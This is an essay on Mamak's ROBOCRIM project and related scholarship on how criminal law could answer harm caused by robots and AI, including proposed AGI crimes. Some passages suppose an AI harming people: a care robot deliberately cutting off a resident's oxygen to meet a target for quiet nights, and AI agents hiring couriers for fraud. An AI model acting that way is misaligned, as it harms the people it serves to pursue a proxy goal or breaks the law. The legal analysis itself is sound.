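Mamak thinks criminal law should respond when a robot causes serious harm, even if neither the robot nor any human deserves blame. In ROBOCRIM he is trying to work out what that response could be. For artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks, or AGI), he wants the law to act before harm happens, and he has proposed new crimes for that purpose.

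### Rebuilding the foundations

In the project description on CORDIS, Mamak asks how to rebuild the philosophical foundations of criminal law to accommodate robots, whereas legal scholars usually ask how to fit robots into criminal law. Under the usual approach, when a robot kills someone, the law must either find a guilty human or treat the robot as guilty. Mamak's approach allows the law to respond even if nobody is guilty. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *Reimagining Criminal Liability* describes a German project with a similar ambition. It contends that the whole framework of criminal law may need restructuring because it centres on freely chosen behaviour.

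The first of ROBOCRIM's three streams covers what robots are under criminal law. The law treats a gun as a tool and an employee as someone who can commit crimes. A robot that learns from experience fits neither category well.

It is also hard to say which machines are robots. Mel Siegel, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Serious Science that the classical definition, a machine that senses, thinks and acts, also covers most modern washing machines. In *Robot kingdom*, published in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in September 2025, Mamak, Kokkonen and colleagues want to avoid this problem by treating robots like members of the animal kingdom. Mamak says this approach is clearer and more flexible than a definition and saves time in debates.

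The law can often manage without a general definition of a robot. A rule about dangerous dogs works whether or not lawyers agree on what an animal is, and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog told Vice much the same about robots. But biologists group animals by common ancestry, which robots don't have, so someone still has to decide whether a washing machine counts as a robot. A criminal statute would also need its own precise test.

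The second stream is the phenomenological account of criminal law. Mamak presented a draft of it in Florence in June 2025 and called it the project's intellectual core. In his book on crimes against robots, the phenomenological approach meant starting from how robots and attacks on them appear to people. For harm that robots cause, it would presumably mean starting from how people experience the harm, then working out what kind of legal response makes sense of that experience.

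In the third stream, Mamak plans to design model institutions and test them by experiment. Researchers could, for example, describe the same fatal accident to several groups of people, vary what the authorities do next, and ask each group whether justice was done. All the models would treat robots as "initiators of events that require a response from criminal law", which Mamak contrasts with treating them as agents who could be responsible for what they do.

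### A death that nobody could foresee

Suppose a care home uses a robot that has learned, over months of night rounds, that residents sleep better with their doors shut. One night it shuts a door on a resident's oxygen tube, which runs from a machine in the corridor, and she dies. The manufacturer had tested the robot properly and the home had maintained it. A court accepts that nobody could have foreseen the death.

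The night nurse wasn't negligent, because she had no reason to distrust the robot. The programmers had taken the care the law expects. A prosecutor might still argue that it was negligent to put a self-learning machine among frail people at all. Tatjana Hörnle (2024), in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, thinks this could be a reasonable approach when such robots first come on the market. In the long run she would prefer strict licensing and compensation that doesn't depend on proving negligence.

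The case would be more disturbing if the robot had cut off the oxygen on purpose, say to meet a target for quiet nights. If no human had intended or foreseen this, *‘Hard AI Crime’* would class it as a hard AI crime, an intentional act by an AI agent for which no human is criminally responsible. The article also rules out blaming the AI agent, because it currently lacks the capacities that criminal responsibility requires.

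Either way, a criminal case would normally end there, though the family could still sue. On Mamak's approach it could continue, because the robot has initiated an event that calls for a response. The project description doesn't specify what form that response should take. A court might hold a public hearing on how the resident died, declare that her death was more than bad luck, and order the manufacturer to withdraw or retrain that model of robot. It would not need to convict the nurse just to have someone to punish.

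Criminal courts already do something similar with people. In Poland, someone who kills while too mentally ill to understand what they are doing commits no offence, but a criminal court can send them to a secure psychiatric hospital. So Mamak has good reason to think that criminal law can respond without blame. It's less clear that it should do so here, since a product-safety authority could withdraw the care home's robots without a criminal court.

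One reason to involve criminal law is what the philosopher John Danaher calls the retribution gap. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* explains his argument that people want to blame and punish somebody when an agent causes harm, but when the agent is a robot, there may be nobody who deserves it. They may then blame a scapegoat. A formal response from a criminal court could perhaps satisfy some of that demand without punishing someone who doesn't deserve it.

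People's experience of the death also matters on a phenomenological account. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* contrasts being hit by lightning with being hit by a drone, which somebody chose to switch on. The resident's family would probably see her death as more like being hit by the drone. But if the law follows such reactions too closely, it could treat similar deaths differently. A death caused by a robot with a face might lead to a public hearing, while a program that miscalculates drug doses and kills more people leads to a technical report. Experiments could show which response people prefer, but not whether the difference is fair.

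### Blaming the robot or the company

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal lawyer, would allow courts to convict the AI itself. He argues that an AI system can commit a crime if it meets the usual conditions, a forbidden act and the required mental state. He understands mental states such as knowledge roughly as taking in and processing information. Courts already convict companies, which have no minds of their own. He also proposes substitutes for human punishments, such as deleting the software in place of execution.

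Even this might not produce a conviction in the care home case. If the robot never registered the tube, it didn't know it was cutting off the oxygen. A prosecutor would have to show that the robot was negligent, which would require a standard for what a reasonable robot notices.

Abbott and Sarch, in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, draw on corporate and strict liability to build a coherent case for punishing AI, but they reject the idea because they think its drawbacks are too great and the change too radical. They would rather adjust the laws that apply to people and expand civil liability. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, doubt that threatening an AI with punishment would add any deterrence, because its makers can already switch it off or retrain it, so it has little more to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they propose first giving AI systems some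 private-law rights, such as the right to make contracts.

Bartosz Brożek, a legal philosopher at Mamak's university, and Marek Jakubiec reject legal responsibility for autonomous machines on different grounds. In a 2017 article, they accept that a legislature could write such responsibility into a statute, but argue that it would remain law on paper because people don't understand machines as real agents in the way they understand each other. They allow that this could change.

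Mamak agrees with Brożek and Jakubiec that robots shouldn't stand trial as responsible agents, but he thinks criminal law still has a role. Their argument, like his phenomenological account, depends on how ordinary people see machines. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* found that people wanted to punish automated agents but doubted that the punishment would deter anything or give victims retribution. The desire to punish is a problem for Brożek and Jakubiec, since people seem readier to blame machines than they expected. The findings don't give Hallevy much support either, because a punishment that the public considers pointless is a weak basis for creating a new kind of defendant.

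A more familiar answer is to prosecute the company. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* argues that a conviction reaches the people behind the company, for example by putting shareholders' money and officers' careers at risk. American law holds companies responsible for what employees do within the scope of their jobs. Thomas Weigend, a German criminal lawyer, goes further and suggests that the reasons for attributing employees' conduct to a company could also apply to robots. But according to Hörnle, Weigend would limit liability to cases where humans acting for the company were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling the robot.

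Weigend's limit protects companies from punishment for pure bad luck, but it also excludes the care home case from his proposal. Companies are probably the right defendants in most real cases, because someone usually skipped a test or ignored a warning. Mamak's approach is needed only for the remaining cases, and it is uncertain how many there will be. Some scholars think the responsibility gap is overblown, arguing that people who choose to deploy systems they can't understand or control are responsible for what follows.

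The gap may matter more for software than for robots with bodies. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers AI agents that hire people to carry out tasks. If an agent pays a courier to deliver a package that is part of a fraud, the courier's guilt will probably depend on what the courier knew. An innocent courier is only an instrument, and there may be no guilty human behind the agent. The agent fits Mamak's description of an initiator quite well, though it has no body and so isn't a robot in his usual sense.

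### Shared work and the design of robots

Mamak is also writing about cases in which a human is partly to blame. The title of his Oxford paper with Mäkelä and Hakli, "Guilty, but less", suggests that working with a machine can reduce a person's guilt without removing it. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The driver was clearly at fault, but anyone would find it hard to stay attentive for hours while a machine drives.

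Surgery may be a better case for reducing guilt. Janneke de Snaijer, whose study of surgical robots Hörnle summarises, concludes that Swiss law requires surgeons to use new technology but holds them unreasonably accountable for robots. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* also found that people in the United States, Japan and Germany partly excused humans who worked with an autonomous weapon. But a machine can also make a person more guilty. If a car warns its driver that he is falling asleep and he drives on, he has less excuse than a driver who got no warning.

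In November 2025, Mamak gave a paper in Sendai, Japan, called "Can Robot Design Help Mitigate the Risks of Responsibility Gaps?" Design could help in some fairly obvious ways. A robot that records its decisions makes it easier to trace a mistake to the person who made it, and a clear signal at each handover lets a driver know when he is responsible for the car again. These measures would make fault easier to find, but they wouldn't identify anyone at fault in the care home case, because nobody there had done anything wrong.

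O'Keefe and his co-authors (2025) would go further and design AI agents to obey the law, including core parts of criminal law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. That would prevent some harm. Their proposal differs from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which Mamak told the Polish radio station RMF24 he doesn't find helpful in scientific discussion.

Mamak's paper with Puzio, "Agent or Companion? Relational Ease as a Design Hazard in Agentic AI Systems", also concerns design. The hazard it describes is how easily users relate to an AI system that acts on their behalf. This worry is reasonable because a user who thinks of an assistant as a friend may check its work less carefully.

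These three papers were conference papers in 2025, and there is no clear sign that any had been published by late 2026. PhilPeople listed none of them in June 2026, but it also omitted "Robot kingdom", which had been published months earlier.

### AGI crimes

No court could respond after an AGI wiped out humanity, so any useful law has to apply earlier, to the people who build or release the system. In *AGI crimes?*, published online in *AI & Society* in August 2024, Mamak proposes that states create crimes aimed at the existential threats that AGI poses.

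Mamak argues that national criminal law can also be used against a global problem, and he questions the common assumption that such a problem must be tackled internationally first. He argues that AGI crimes could complement other legal measures and perhaps motivate and speed up further regulation. Human cloning is a loose precedent, since Germany made it a crime in 1990, eight years before the Council of Europe opened a treaty protocol against it for signature.

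Such a crime would fill a gap. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen* argues that American law tends not to act on speculation about what might kill people and is better at stopping them from repeating what has already killed. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI only after ChatGPT had been used to help plot a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. With an AGI crime, the legislature would decide in advance that certain conduct is too dangerous, as it does with drunk driving, where a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the driver would have hit someone.

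However, there is no test for AGI comparable to measuring the alcohol in a driver's blood. *The problem with defining an AGI* argues that a ban can't work unless it specifies what it prohibits. A law against building AI "that could cause extinction" gives little guidance to a developer who sincerely believes the model is safe. *What could a policy banning AGI look like* offers placeholder wording about programs that learn, perform tasks or answer questions "in full generality", which might already cover a good chatbot. A fixed limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to check, but it would become less useful as developers learned to build stronger models with less computing. Treating robots as a kingdom without defining them may work in philosophy, but a researcher who faces prison needs to know what the law prohibits.

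Enforcement is difficult for a single country. Hörnle accepts that criminal law is the logical way to suppress an activity altogether, but she warns that domestic rules make little sense for products that circulate in global markets. A Polish criminal law against AGI would usually not cover a Polish researcher at a Californian company unless the United States had a similar law, because Polish criminal law normally applies to citizens abroad only if the act is also a crime where they commit it. An American offence would matter far more because several of the leading companies are in the United States.

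That leads to the objection that a country would only hold back its own developers. Daily Journal's *Who's guilty when AI helps kill* asks whether prosecutions would give less ethical competitors the advantage in the AGI race. Miskolczi, a prosecutor who was chief codifier of Hungary's Criminal Code, is more pessimistic. He argues in AI Laws' *Human futures in the age of Artificial General Intelligence* that states protect such different values that no uniform law on AGI is possible, and that some states would evade such a law even if it existed.

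Mamak's argument that national criminal bans could speed up wider regulation is a partial answer. A government that has banned AGI has a strong interest in persuading others to do the same, because otherwise its companies lose out. But it could also respond to that pressure by repealing the ban. A treaty would still have to be enforced. *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (Opinio Juris, 2025) describes discussion of how to enforce a moratorium as only just emerging, and suggests studying the International Criminal Court as a model, without treating it as best practice.

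Deterrence is probably the best argument for using criminal law in particular. A company can budget for a fine, but its researchers would have to serve a prison sentence themselves. *What could a policy banning AGI look like* suggests that even investigations might discourage some of them. The threat would be less likely to deter someone who expects AGI to cure cancer or thinks a rival will build it anyway. It might also deter researchers who need to study powerful models to make them safer.

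By late 2026, probably no country had made developing AGI a crime. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, but as *The problem with defining an AGI* points out, a company can still build the banned systems internally, and the main penalty is a fine. Others have also considered criminal law. *Arrival of Singularity and Role of Criminal Law*, published by Chuo University in Japan, discusses using it to limit AGI research. *Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, written by campaigners against superintelligence, suggests that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.
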